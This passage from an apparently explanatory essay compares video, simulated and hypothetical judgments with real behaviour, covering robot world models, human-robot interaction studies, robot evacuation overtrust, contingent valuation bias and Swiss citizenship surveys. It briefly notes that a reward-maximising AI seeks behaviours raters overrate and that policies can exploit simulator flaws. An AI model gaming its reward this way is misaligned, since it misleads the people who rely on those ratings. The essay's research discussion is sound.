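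Success rates could match perfectly even if the individual verdicts did not. A policy could succeed in 40 of the 80 test cases on video and in the other 40 on the robot. That would do no harm to someone choosing between policies, but a reward model trained on those videos would learn from 80 wrong labels. The evaluators also had an easy, factual question to answer, such as whether the grapes were in the box, so these experiments test depiction error and provide little evidence about whether people would like the robot's behaviour.

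### When a program scores the videos

Other researchers have replaced the human evaluators with a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about images. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that this method preserved the relative ranking of robot policies. Their simulator reproduced the robot arm's movements well but had difficulty with realistic contact between objects.

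*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports much closer agreement. The researchers compared six policies in the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations, and used GPT-5 to judge success in the generated videos. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. Their simulator received an opening picture and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy didn't have to react to generated images. This probably made the test easier than Choromanski and colleagues', in which a mistake in one picture could affect the robot's next movement.

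A simulator's ranking of robot policies can depend on how much computing it uses. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five simulators on three policies and 17 tasks. These simulators refine each prediction over several steps. With only two steps, the simulators that had learned to compress images only by reproducing them ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot. Two simulators whose compression also took account of changes over time kept the correct order.

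With automatic scoring, the simulator can show the wrong outcome and the program can misread what it shows. The researchers tested the program on 48 recordings of real robots that people had already labelled. That is a sensible check, but real recordings don't contain objects that appear from nowhere, as simulated videos can. A high correlation with the real robot shows that the simulator and the scoring program work well together, but not that people would give the same verdicts on the videos.

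Simulators can also make tasks look too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, with five real runs and 11 generated ones for each pairing of policy and task. Both simulators it compared overstated the robots' progress, whereas Choromanski and colleagues' simulator had understated robots' success. A designer therefore can't correct for the error by adjusting every simulator's results by the same amount.

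The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that generated videos are useful for ranking policies even when the success rates don't match. But another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that the ranking may fail for a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Reward learning is especially vulnerable to this because it keeps producing new policies.

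### The same robot live and on video

Researchers in human-robot interaction have asked more subjective questions, such as whether a robot comes too close. For *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (2006), Woods, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring a television remote control to each of 15 people as they sat in an armchair. It approached from the front, the left or the right. They also watched videos of these approaches with an actor in the chair, filmed partly from the actor's point of view. Half saw the live robot first.

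One person couldn't choose a favourite direction from the video. The table shows the choices of the other 14.

| Favourite live | Front on video | Left on video | Right on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Seven people preferred the right, six the left and one the front, both live and on video. Although the totals were identical, six of the 14 people had changed their answer. The other eight (57%) gave the same answer both times, only slightly more than the 44% or so expected by chance with these totals. Woods and colleagues explain that many people had no strong preference between left and right. If so, some would probably have changed their answer after a second live trial too.

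People were more consistent about what they disliked. Of the 13 who named a least favourite direction both times, 11 gave the same answer, usually the front. Thirteen of the 15 judged the robot's speed the same way both times. Comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the live robot and the video, although a study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Many participants also had a background in computing or robotics.

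*Methodological Issues in HRI*, a larger study of 42 people by Woods, Dautenhahn and colleagues, again found high agreement between live and video trials. In both, people disliked a robot coming straight at them, especially when they were sitting down or had their back to a wall. They preferred it to approach from the front left or front right.

Video has also predicted how people judge a robot's social behaviour in person. Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, showed 385 people first-person videos of a robot that needed help to get through the outside door of a building. The robot behaved in four ways, and its behaviour affected how socially intelligent it seemed and how willing people were to help. They then tested two of these behaviours with 26 people who met the robot in person, and the results confirmed the findings from the videos.

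People found a robot's signals much harder to understand in person than on video. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested five messages, including a request for attention and an announcement that the robot was about to turn. The robot gave each message either with coloured lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which could speak and gesture. Online, 97 people watched videos and interpreted 65% of the messages correctly. At a museum in Munich, 139 people watched the real robot and interpreted 35% correctly.

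When the researchers combined both settings, people still understood the humanoid better than the lights, with 55% correct answers against 42%. The videos could therefore help a designer choose between the two, but a designer who relied on them would greatly overestimate how many people would understand the robot in person. The robot's physical presence may not have caused the drop, because online participants could replay a video, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30 and saw the robot from different angles.

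People can trust a robot less in person than online even when they rate its helpfulness similarly. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares an online study with a physical one in which a robot gave people spoken instructions for a wiring task. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly (4.21 online and 4.60 in person), but ratings of trust and competence were lower in person (5.74 online and 4.87 in person, p = 0.037). People in the physical study had to handle the wires and check whether a lamp came on, so they had more opportunity to notice unclear instructions.

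Reviews of this research disagree about how much physical presence matters. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive and viewed more positively in the room than on a screen. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) instead pooled the numerical results of earlier studies and found no significant difference in how human-like a robot seemed, how strongly people felt its social presence or how engaged they were. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a similar analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, found no significant effect on acceptance, which included trust.

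These averages don't establish that a robot on a screen is equivalent to one in the room. Esterwood and colleagues' main averages each came from only 9 to 11 studies, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. For social presence, the 95% confidence interval for the average correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.16, so a sizeable difference remains possible. Physical presence may also matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and Esterwood and colleagues recommend that researchers study when it matters.

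Whether a robot is on screen or in the room may matter when it makes a strange request. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room. They also gave it more personal space there. The video showed a real robot, so an unrealistic simulation can't explain these differences.

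### Following a robot that has got lost

An emergency is a harder test, because people must decide quickly whether to rely on a robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) studied this decision using virtual mazes that resembled office buildings, in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants recruited online chose whether to let a robot guide them to the exit. The robot led them straight there, took a long detour, or stopped at a place with no exit. Participants then chose again for a second maze.

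In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus in each maze, but the bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds. In another, the researchers told 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and said they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table covers the people who used the robot in the first maze. In each experiment, 30 of these people had an efficient robot and 60 had one that performed poorly.

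| Experiment and first robot | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, efficient | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, poor | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, efficient | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, poor | about 50% | about 36% |

In the bonus experiment, many people used a robot they said they didn't trust, some out of curiosity and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. People's choices matched their stated trust more closely in the emergency experiment, even though the danger was imaginary and they received the same $2 whether they escaped or not. Several participants wrote that they had taken the emergency seriously. Robinette and colleagues conclude that money may be a poor way to create a sense of risk.

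Robinette and other researchers at Georgia Tech also staged an emergency in a real building, in an experiment they presented in 2016 as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot first guided each of 26 people in an ordinary task, and half of them saw it perform poorly. According to AFCEA, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes led people into the wrong room. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot.

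The difference from the virtual emergency is too large to be a coincidence. If people in the building had abandoned a robot that performed poorly as often as people in the maze did, the chance that all 13 who had seen it fail would follow it again would be about 1 in 8,000.

The researchers then tried more obvious failures. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked emergency exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Excluding the original 26, 11 of the remaining 16 followed. The researchers could persuade people not to follow only by having the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some went with it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

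### Was it the smoke?

The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. This is plausible and fits the finding that people are more likely to carry out strange requests from a robot in the room. But the two experiments differed in several other ways.

The robot in the maze had failed at the same job it was about to do again, while the one in the building had failed at an ordinary task, and people may have assumed that it would do better in an emergency. Before each maze, participants were also asked directly whether they wanted the robot. They had read that people with a bad robot typically did not survive, while about half of those without a robot did. Participants in the building were not given these odds, and the robot was already in front of them when the alarm went off.

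The participants also differed, with mostly college students in the building and people averaging about 31 online. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers considered that the students might be more trusting of technology, or might have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. The students might also have realised that the smoke was harmless. If so, they knew they risked little by following the robot, and their choice is weaker evidence that they would have trusted it with their lives.

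A fair comparison would use the same robot, the same mistake and the same choice in a virtual building and a real one, and assign people to the two at random. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, cite work by Atkinson and Clark which found that people's behaviour in dangerous situations carries over to virtual environments. The evacuation experiments are therefore weak evidence against virtual trials in general, but they do show how dangerous it could be to rely on one. A designer who had seen only the maze results would expect about half of the evacuees to abandon a faulty robot, and might not prepare for a crowd that follows it into a dark room.

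Rankings generally carried over from the screen to the room better than the size of the ratings or success rates. Videos usually showed which robot policy was better and which signal was clearer, but not how often the robot would succeed or how many people would understand the signal. Comfort ratings also carried over in the small studies of approaching robots, at least for groups. Results for trust were mixed, and the largest gap appeared when researchers observed whether people followed a robot instead of asking them to rate one.

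## What people say they would pay and what they pay

Economists have measured the gap between what people say and what they do more thoroughly than robotics researchers have, because they can measure both in money. If people say they would pay $40 and then pay $20, the ratio of hypothetical to real is 2. Their experiments also isolate hypothetical bias unusually well, because everyone reads the same description of the same product or programme and the main difference is whether they have to pay.

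### The price of an oil spill

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. An interviewer describes a programme, such as one that would make oil spills less likely, and explains what damage it would prevent and how people would pay for it. The interviewer then asks for the most the person would pay, or names a sum and asks for a yes or no, as in a referendum. Researchers multiply the average answer by the number of households to get a national total, so an average of $20 across 100 million households comes to $2 billion.

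Courts and regulators became interested in such totals because ordinary accounting misses part of the damage from pollution. After a spill, a fishing fleet can multiply its lost catch by the price of fish. But a person in Ohio who will never visit Alaska may still care about its coast, and nothing that person buys shows how much. In 1989, the year the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, a federal appeals court let government claims for pollution damage include this kind of loss. The court also accepted contingent valuation as a way to measure it, as long as the surveys avoided inflating the answers, according to *Natural Resources*, a report for Congress (Breedlove, 1999). The amount a polluter owed could now depend on what people said they would pay. One of the method's most prominent uses was to value the damage from the Exxon Valdez spill.

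The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for oil spills, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such answers were reliable. The panel took the critics seriously in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). In one study, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, and that the number of birds had little effect on the amount. They also doubted that a household willing to pay $50 to prevent one spill would pay another $50 for every other environmental problem, since the total could exceed its income.

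Defenders replied that the survey had described the 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and the 200,000 as about 2%, so both may have sounded like tiny losses. They admitted that many early surveys were poor, but thought better ones could meet most of the objections.

The panel concluded that careful surveys could give a court a starting point. It expected people to overstate what they would pay, and saw no mechanical way to correct their answers. It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated sum, and reminders of what else the money could buy. The dispute continued. Hausman (1993) collected 500 pages of studies by critics in *Contingent valuation a critical assessment*. On the other side, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) called the debate "highly charged" in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* Six of them had also written the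 Exxon Valdez survey.

The defenders' best practical argument is that leaving these losses out of a claim values them at zero, which is certainly wrong if people care about the coast. When people exaggerate, a survey is more accurate than zero only if its estimate is less than twice the true value. If the true value is $10, an estimate of $15 is off by $5, while an estimate of $20 is off by $10, the same error as zero.

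### One group answers and another pays

In one such test, described by Arrow and colleagues, Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether it would contribute to the Montana Nature Conservancy to keep enough water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. They offered a similar group the chance to contribute immediately. More people responded, and more were willing to give, when the contribution was hypothetical. But the people who actually gave contributed about as much each as the hypothetical donors said they would.

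The exaggeration was therefore mainly in the number of donors. Suppose 30 people in 100 say they would give $20, and 10 in 100 actually do. The average per person is $6 in the survey and $2 in reality, a ratio of 3, although every donor gives the $20 that the survey predicted.

Duffield and Patterson thought the difference was small and predictable enough for analysts to correct for it by adjusting survey answers downward. In other tests, people also overstated what they would pay or buy. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. A survey about strawberries, an ordinary product with a price, overestimated the quantity people would buy by up to 50%.

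Even the real payments in such experiments are slightly artificial. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, describes a classroom that researchers set up as a shop, where participants had actual money to spend. People who know someone is watching may spend more generously than they would alone, so the economist Wuyang Hu suspects that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

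### Why the median is small and the average large

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) collected 28 studies that had asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way. For each of 83 comparisons, it divided the hypothetical amount by the real one. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) later analysed 131 studies and found that, on average, people said they would pay almost twice what they paid. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) calculated 462 ratios from 87 studies and also found a factor of about two. The table shows how much the averages differ from the medians.

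| Ratios of hypothetical to real payment | Number | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| Surveys without a remedy for the bias | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Surveys with a remedy | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

A few very large ratios pull the average up. In Murphy and colleagues' data, 70% of the ratios were below 2, but the largest was 25. The ten largest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. The median, or middle value, would be the same whether the largest ratio were 10 or 100.

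Averaging ratios also exaggerates the bias slightly, because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. Suppose people in one study say they would pay twice what they actually pay, and people in another say they would pay half. These errors are equal and opposite in proportion, but the average ratio is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 rather than 1. Analysts often average the logarithms of the ratios instead, so that the two errors cancel.

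In the median case, people overstate what they would pay by about 40%. Knowing the median may be enough for a company that surveys demand for dozens of products. A court that relies on one survey has more reason to worry about extreme overstatements, especially since Murphy and colleagues found nothing that the extreme cases had in common. The problem is worse for an AI system that maximises a learned reward, because it searches for the behaviours that people overrate most.

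The ratio of what people say they would pay to what they pay also tended to rise with the stated amount. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say $7.18 pay about half of that, while people who say $26.55 pay less than 40%. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because exaggerating raises both the stated amount and the ratio. The figures also depend on the model, and elsewhere the same researchers put the ratio for a $10 answer at about 1.

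### Why people overstate

People answering a hypothetical question don't have to pay the amount they name. Arrow and colleagues point out that someone asked for the most they would pay can name a large sum to make a point. A person may also want to please an interviewer who seems to favour the environment, or may not think about what they would have to give up. Answers can also be too low, because a person who would pay might say no if they think the oil company should pay instead.

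Only some of these reasons apply to people who judge AI behaviour. A contractor scoring clips of a car isn't being asked to support a good cause and has no bill to forget about. But the contractor isn't in the car, so a careless answer has no consequences for them, just as it has none for someone saying what they would hypothetically pay.

Economic theory is little help in predicting the size of hypothetical bias. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that adding two factors from research on how people actually choose, task familiarity and contextual cues, substantially improved the predictions.

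Researchers analysing the same literature have reached opposite conclusions about simpler factors. Atozou and colleagues list three analyses that found less bias for private goods, such as food, than for public ones, such as clean rivers, and one that found more. Their own analysis found no significant difference. Murphy and colleagues suspected that students exaggerate more than other adults, but couldn't separate this from the effect of answering in a classroom. Penn and Hu found no difference between students and other adults. Researchers also disagree about whether the same people should answer the hypothetical question and then pay. People who have just said $20 might pay $20 to be consistent. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in such studies, but Atozou and colleagues found less when different people answered and paid.

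Hypothetical bias seems to depend heavily on whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would accept in payment. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, examined studies that asked what people would accept. Most showed no hypothetical bias, or less than studies of what people would pay. In their own field experiment with containers of honey, hypothetical and real answers did not differ significantly. The NOAA panel had advised against asking what people would accept because it expected unrealistically high answers. The bias measured with one form of question may therefore be a poor guide to the bias in another, even when the same people answer about the same thing.

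### Warnings and confident answers

The simplest remedy is for the researcher to warn people, before asking the question, that respondents often overstate what they would spend, and ask them not to do so. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crane reports that Penn and Hu found the warning reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 41%.

Atozou and colleagues measured the effect differently but found a very similar result. In their model, a warning lowers the ratio by about 25%. That would reduce the average ratio from 2.52 to 1.90, closing 41% of its distance to 1.

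Some earlier experiments found that warnings had no effect. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, offer a plausible explanation: warnings work better when the bias is larger, so those experiments may have had little bias to correct. Warnings also worked better when combined with other remedies or a reminder of the person's budget.

Researchers can warn people about a bias only if they know its direction. People usually overstate what they would pay, but nobody has established whether people who judge a car from a desk are generally too bold or too cautious. A warning in the wrong direction would make their answers worse.

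Another remedy is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and to count an uncertain yes as a no. Penn and Hu found that this closed 99% of the gap. In Atozou and colleagues' model, it lowers the ratio by 47%, about twice as much as a warning does.

The method can also overcorrect. A 47% reduction would lower the average ratio from 2.52 to 1.32, but it would also lower the median from 1.58 to 0.83, so a typical survey would understate real payments. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, also found strong evidence that certainty questions can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it.

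The estimate depends heavily on how certain a person must be for a yes to count. Suppose that 60 people in 100 say yes and 40 would really pay. If 45 of the 60 rate their certainty at 7 out of 10 or higher, and 25 rate it at 9 or higher, a cut-off of 7 gives an estimate slightly too high and a cut-off of 9 gives one far too low. The researcher can find the right cut-off only by observing some real payments.

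The same is true of rescaling, which divides every answer by a fixed number. A divisor of 2 matches the average exaggeration, but it would have produced an underestimate in the 70% of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons where the ratio was below 2. Some researchers instead run a small experiment with real payments for the product and use the result to correct a larger survey. This is more defensible, but it requires a real version of the thing, which an engineer with a dangerous robot wants to avoid. Rescaling could help to decide whether a behaviour clears a safety threshold, but it leaves every ranking unchanged, so it can't correct a judge who prefers the wrong behaviour.

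Overall, the remedies have a good record. Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that reported results with and without a remedy, and the average ratio was lower with the remedy in all nine. Across the nine studies, the mean ratio fell from 5.42 to 1.59 and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. But the uncorrected mean of 5.42 is about twice the mean for the whole collection, so these were unusually bad cases with a lot of room to improve.

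### Making the answer count

The remaining remedy is consequentiality, which means that people believe their answers could affect what happens. Carson and Groves argued in 2007 that people who believe this reveal what they would really pay, even if the survey isn't itself a sale.

The logic is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Suppose that a programme is worth V dollars to a person and would cost them D dollars, and that a yes raises the chance of its going ahead by p. Then

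advantage of saying yes = p × (V − D)

Suppose a programme is worth $20 to a person and costs them $40, and p is the chance that their answer decides whether it goes ahead. Saying yes loses them $20 × p on average, so in theory even a small chance of influence gives them a reason to answer honestly and say no. If p is zero, both answers have the same result and they have no reason to prefer the honest one.

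The size of p probably matters too. If a yes raises the programme's chances by one in a thousand, the dishonest answer costs the person 2 cents on average, and many people would give up 2 cents to feel generous or to please an interviewer. Respondents also have to believe that the survey has some influence. Atozou and colleagues credit Carson and Groves, and a 2012 paper by Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, with the idea of using perceived consequentiality as a remedy. Surveys that apply it may ask people whether they think their answers will count.

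Penn and Hu found that consequentiality closed 95% of the gap, but the evidence for it is thinner than for warnings. In Atozou and colleagues' collection, 17 observations came from surveys with an explicit question about consequences, compared with 79 from surveys that used a warning. The treatment also varies. Crane describes it as emphasising the importance of honest answers, which is weaker than giving those answers a real chance of deciding the outcome.

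Economists have designed auctions in which honest bidding is the best strategy when the money is real, but the rules can't make up for a lack of real stakes. Penn and Hu found that auctions did little to reduce hypothetical bias compared with a simple vote. For private goods, Atozou and colleagues found more bias with methods that would reward honesty if the stakes were real, perhaps because an auction with pretend money confuses people.

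### When averages agree and effects don't

Most of these studies test whether people give the same answers with and without real stakes. An engineer comparing two behaviours needs to know whether people see the same difference between them in both cases. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) shows that an answer to the first question doesn't settle the second.

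Suppose passengers in a real car rate two ways of dealing with a cyclist on a narrow road. The table compares their ratings with those of two imaginary groups who rate the same manoeuvres on a screen.

| | In a real car | Generous raters on a screen | Impatient raters on a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind the cyclist | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Squeezing past | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average rating | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
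| Effect of squeezing past | −3 | −3 | +1 |

The impatient raters' average is exactly right, so a conventional test would show no hypothetical bias, even though they prefer the wrong manoeuvre. The generous raters compare the manoeuvres perfectly but would fail the test because their average is off by 2 points.

Fitzgerald expresses this with a standard statistical model:

answer = a + b × change + c × hypothetical + d × change × hypothetical

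Here "change" is 1 if the car squeezes past and 0 if it waits, and "hypothetical" is 1 if nothing is at stake and 0 otherwise. The effect of the change is b with real stakes and b + d without them, so only d can distort it. The usual test subtracts the average real answer from the average hypothetical answer, which gives c + d × (the share of people who saw the car squeeze past). For the impatient raters, c is −2 and d is 4. If half of them see each manoeuvre, the result is −2 + 4 × 0.5 = 0.

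In a preference comparison, c affects both behaviours equally and cancels out, like other shared errors. The comparison therefore depends on d, and the large literature on how much people overstate what they would pay contains little information about d.

To see how far the two measures can differ in practice, Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both whether the stakes were real and something else. In one, each player divided five euros with a stranger. The money started either in the player's envelope, and the player could give some away, or in the stranger's, and the player could take some. The stranger's share was about 9 percentage points larger when the money was hypothetical. The effect on that share of having to give instead of take was about 10 points lower than with real money. If equal numbers of players had each version, hypothetical money raised the stranger's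 share by about 14 points when players took and by less than 5 points when they gave.

In another experiment, people chose whether to buy yogurt, some of them in a virtual-reality supermarket. When the choice was hypothetical, the share who chose to buy was 18 percentage points higher, but the effect of virtual reality differed by only 5 points. The last experiment tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a guess. Switching between real and hypothetical stakes shifted the average guess by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and changed the effect of each one-point increase in the irrelevant number by 0.02 points. Fitzgerald calls this a difference of 99.7%, but most of it arises because the second figure is per point. Over the full 100-point range, the change would be about 2 points.

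None of the three changes in effect was statistically significant, so the re-analyses don't prove that hypothetical stakes distorted any of these effects. They can't rule it out either, because such changes are hard to detect. A change half the size of an effect takes eight times as many observations to detect as the effect itself.

The clearest case is a vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites. People who said they were willing to get vaccinated were much more likely to do so, which would normally count as good evidence for the survey. But an incentive based on donations made people say they were less willing to get vaccinated when it actually made them more likely to, so a health service that chose its incentives by survey would have rejected one that worked. Both effects were statistically significant.

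Fitzgerald adds that the distortion can differ for every change, so researchers can't infer much about one incentive from a test of another. Reward learning may involve thousands of comparisons between different behaviours, too many to check against real choices. He recommends real stakes wherever possible, and suggests that researchers who can't make every choice count should select a few at random and tell participants in advance. For ordinary driving, though not for crashes, an engineer could do something similar by telling raters that one of their answers will decide how a car drives them home.

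Some evidence suggests that survey respondents' comparisons are more reliable than the amounts they say they would pay. Arrow and colleagues report that market researchers, who can eventually check their surveys against sales, predict relative demand better than absolute demand. They therefore suggest that the government establish values for a few standard oil spills, so that later surveys could ask whether a new spill was worse than one of these and less bad than another.

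The study of dying birds doesn't contradict this, because each person saw only one number. Anyone shown both programmes side by side, at the same price, would surely choose to save 200,000 birds over 2,000. The panel rejected side-by-side comparison for its own purpose, because it would make people's answers depend on the number of birds without showing that they valued the birds that way. But it helps an engineer who only needs to know which behaviour is better, because the people judging can see the difference.

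### Readers who preferred a human author

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared how an authorship label affected what people said with how it affected what they would give up. They had the language model GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 American participants read the same text. Half were led to believe Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from an AI system.

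The story stopped in the middle. To read the end, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of typing out a text. The researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much read the ending and gave up the amount drawn, not the amount offered. Participants therefore did best by offering exactly what the ending was worth to them. If it was worth 20 cents, a reader who offered 30 might have to pay 25, and a reader who offered 10 would miss the ending at a price of 15.

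Participants who thought the story was AI-written rated it lower, especially for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. The overall difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which puts their average rating at about the 39th percentile of the other group's ratings. But the two groups' offers differed on average by only 0.2 cents in money and 0.04 minutes in work, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups also spent about the same time reading.

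Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing, and only 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Most of the 37% considered human writing more meaningful, and many were concerned about writers' livelihoods. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation, but offers still did not differ significantly.

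This tests the label's effect directly, since nothing else varied. If Abel and Johnson had relied on people's own predictions, they would have concluded that the label reduces what a large minority will pay. The result is less certain for that minority than for the whole sample, because only about 240 people were in the minority, too few to detect a small difference.

The stakes were also low and the setting unusual. Participants made their offers halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. Someone choosing a book in a shop might avoid the AI label from the start, or pay extra for a human author because others would see the choice. Abel and Johnson acknowledge both possibilities.

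The lower ratings may also be sincere. A reader can find a story less authentic and still want to know how it ends. A reward model trained on these ratings would penalise the AI label for no reason if the developer wanted to predict what readers would pay for. For a developer who wanted writing that readers consider authentic, the offers would be the wrong measure.

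## Survey choices compared with Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares these votes with survey answers about invented applicants. The comparison can test whether a detail that changes people's real choices also changes their hypothetical ones, which is the question Fitzgerald raised.

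Before each referendum, voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and degree of integration. They voted by secret ballot on one applicant at a time, and anyone who received more yes than no votes became a Swiss citizen.

Applicants' origin mattered far more than any other attribute. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, while sex, age and years spent in Switzerland made almost no difference.

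### Five ways to ask

In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens, chosen at random from the municipalities that had held citizenship votes. The main analysis covers people aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in those votes. Each person completed ten online tasks, for which a program randomly combined each applicant's seven attributes.

Some people read a short paragraph about each applicant (a vignette), while others saw a table of attributes that looked like a CV (a conjoint). Each type showed applicants either one at a time or in pairs, which made four formats. People who saw pairs in these formats could accept both applicants, one or neither. In a fifth format, people had to choose one applicant from each pair.

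For each format, Hainmueller and colleagues estimated 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands, and compared them with the effects in the real votes. If an attribute raised the rejection rate by 18 points in the votes and 10 in the survey, the error was 8 points. They also used each format's results to predict how voters had treated the real applicants. The last column of the table shows the correlation between these predictions and the actual share of no votes. A model fitted to the votes reached a correlation of 0.58, which is the most that a survey could achieve by this method.

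| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Pair in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Pair in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Pair in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

The average errors look small partly because most attributes hardly mattered to voters. Only four of the 21 effects were large, those for Turkey and three groups from the former Yugoslavia. A survey that found no effect for any attribute would therefore have been off by only 3 or 4 points on average. The single-paragraph version of the survey was no more accurate than that. It showed no statistically significant effect of origin, although it looked the most like the leaflets. The version that showed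 a pair of applicants in a table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly.

Of the five survey designs, the forced choice is the most similar to the comparisons used to train reward models. It also captured the penalty for origin, but it gave applicants born in Switzerland a 21-point advantage that hardly existed in the votes. This may be because someone who would have voted yes to both applicants in a real referendum has to reject one in the survey, so even a slight preference for the longer-established applicant decides the choice.

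None of the formats predicted the overall rejection rate well. The paired table format gave a rate of about 21%, whereas the real rate was 37%. The forced choice format came closer only because it fixes the rate at 50%. The best format did, however, show which attributes counted against applicants.

### Why pairs did better

Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they saw two applicants side by side. Someone who wants to finish a survey quickly can accept everybody. With single applicants, 72% of people accepted everybody when they read paragraphs and 70% when they read tables. With pairs, the figures were 63% and 56%.

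When people accept every applicant, their answers hide the effects of the applicants' attributes. If 72% of people accept all applicants and the other 28% penalise Turkish applicants by 18 points, the penalty in the whole sample is only about 5 points. Across the formats, the estimated effects of origin shrank roughly as the share of people who accepted everyone rose.

However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. People who saw pairs judged 20 applicants in ten tasks, so they had twice as many opportunities to reject someone as people who saw single applicants. They spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but about 20% less per applicant. Some people may also have sincerely wanted to accept everyone. Seeing applicants in pairs could also have helped, because a difference in origin is easier to notice when the two countries appear side by side. The study wasn't designed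 to separate these explanations.

### The university sample

The researchers repeated the forced-choice survey with students and staff of a large university in Zurich. These participants penalised German applicants by 10 points and Austrians by 8, but did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Fourteen of the 21 effects differed significantly from those in the votes, compared with six for the main sample in the same format.

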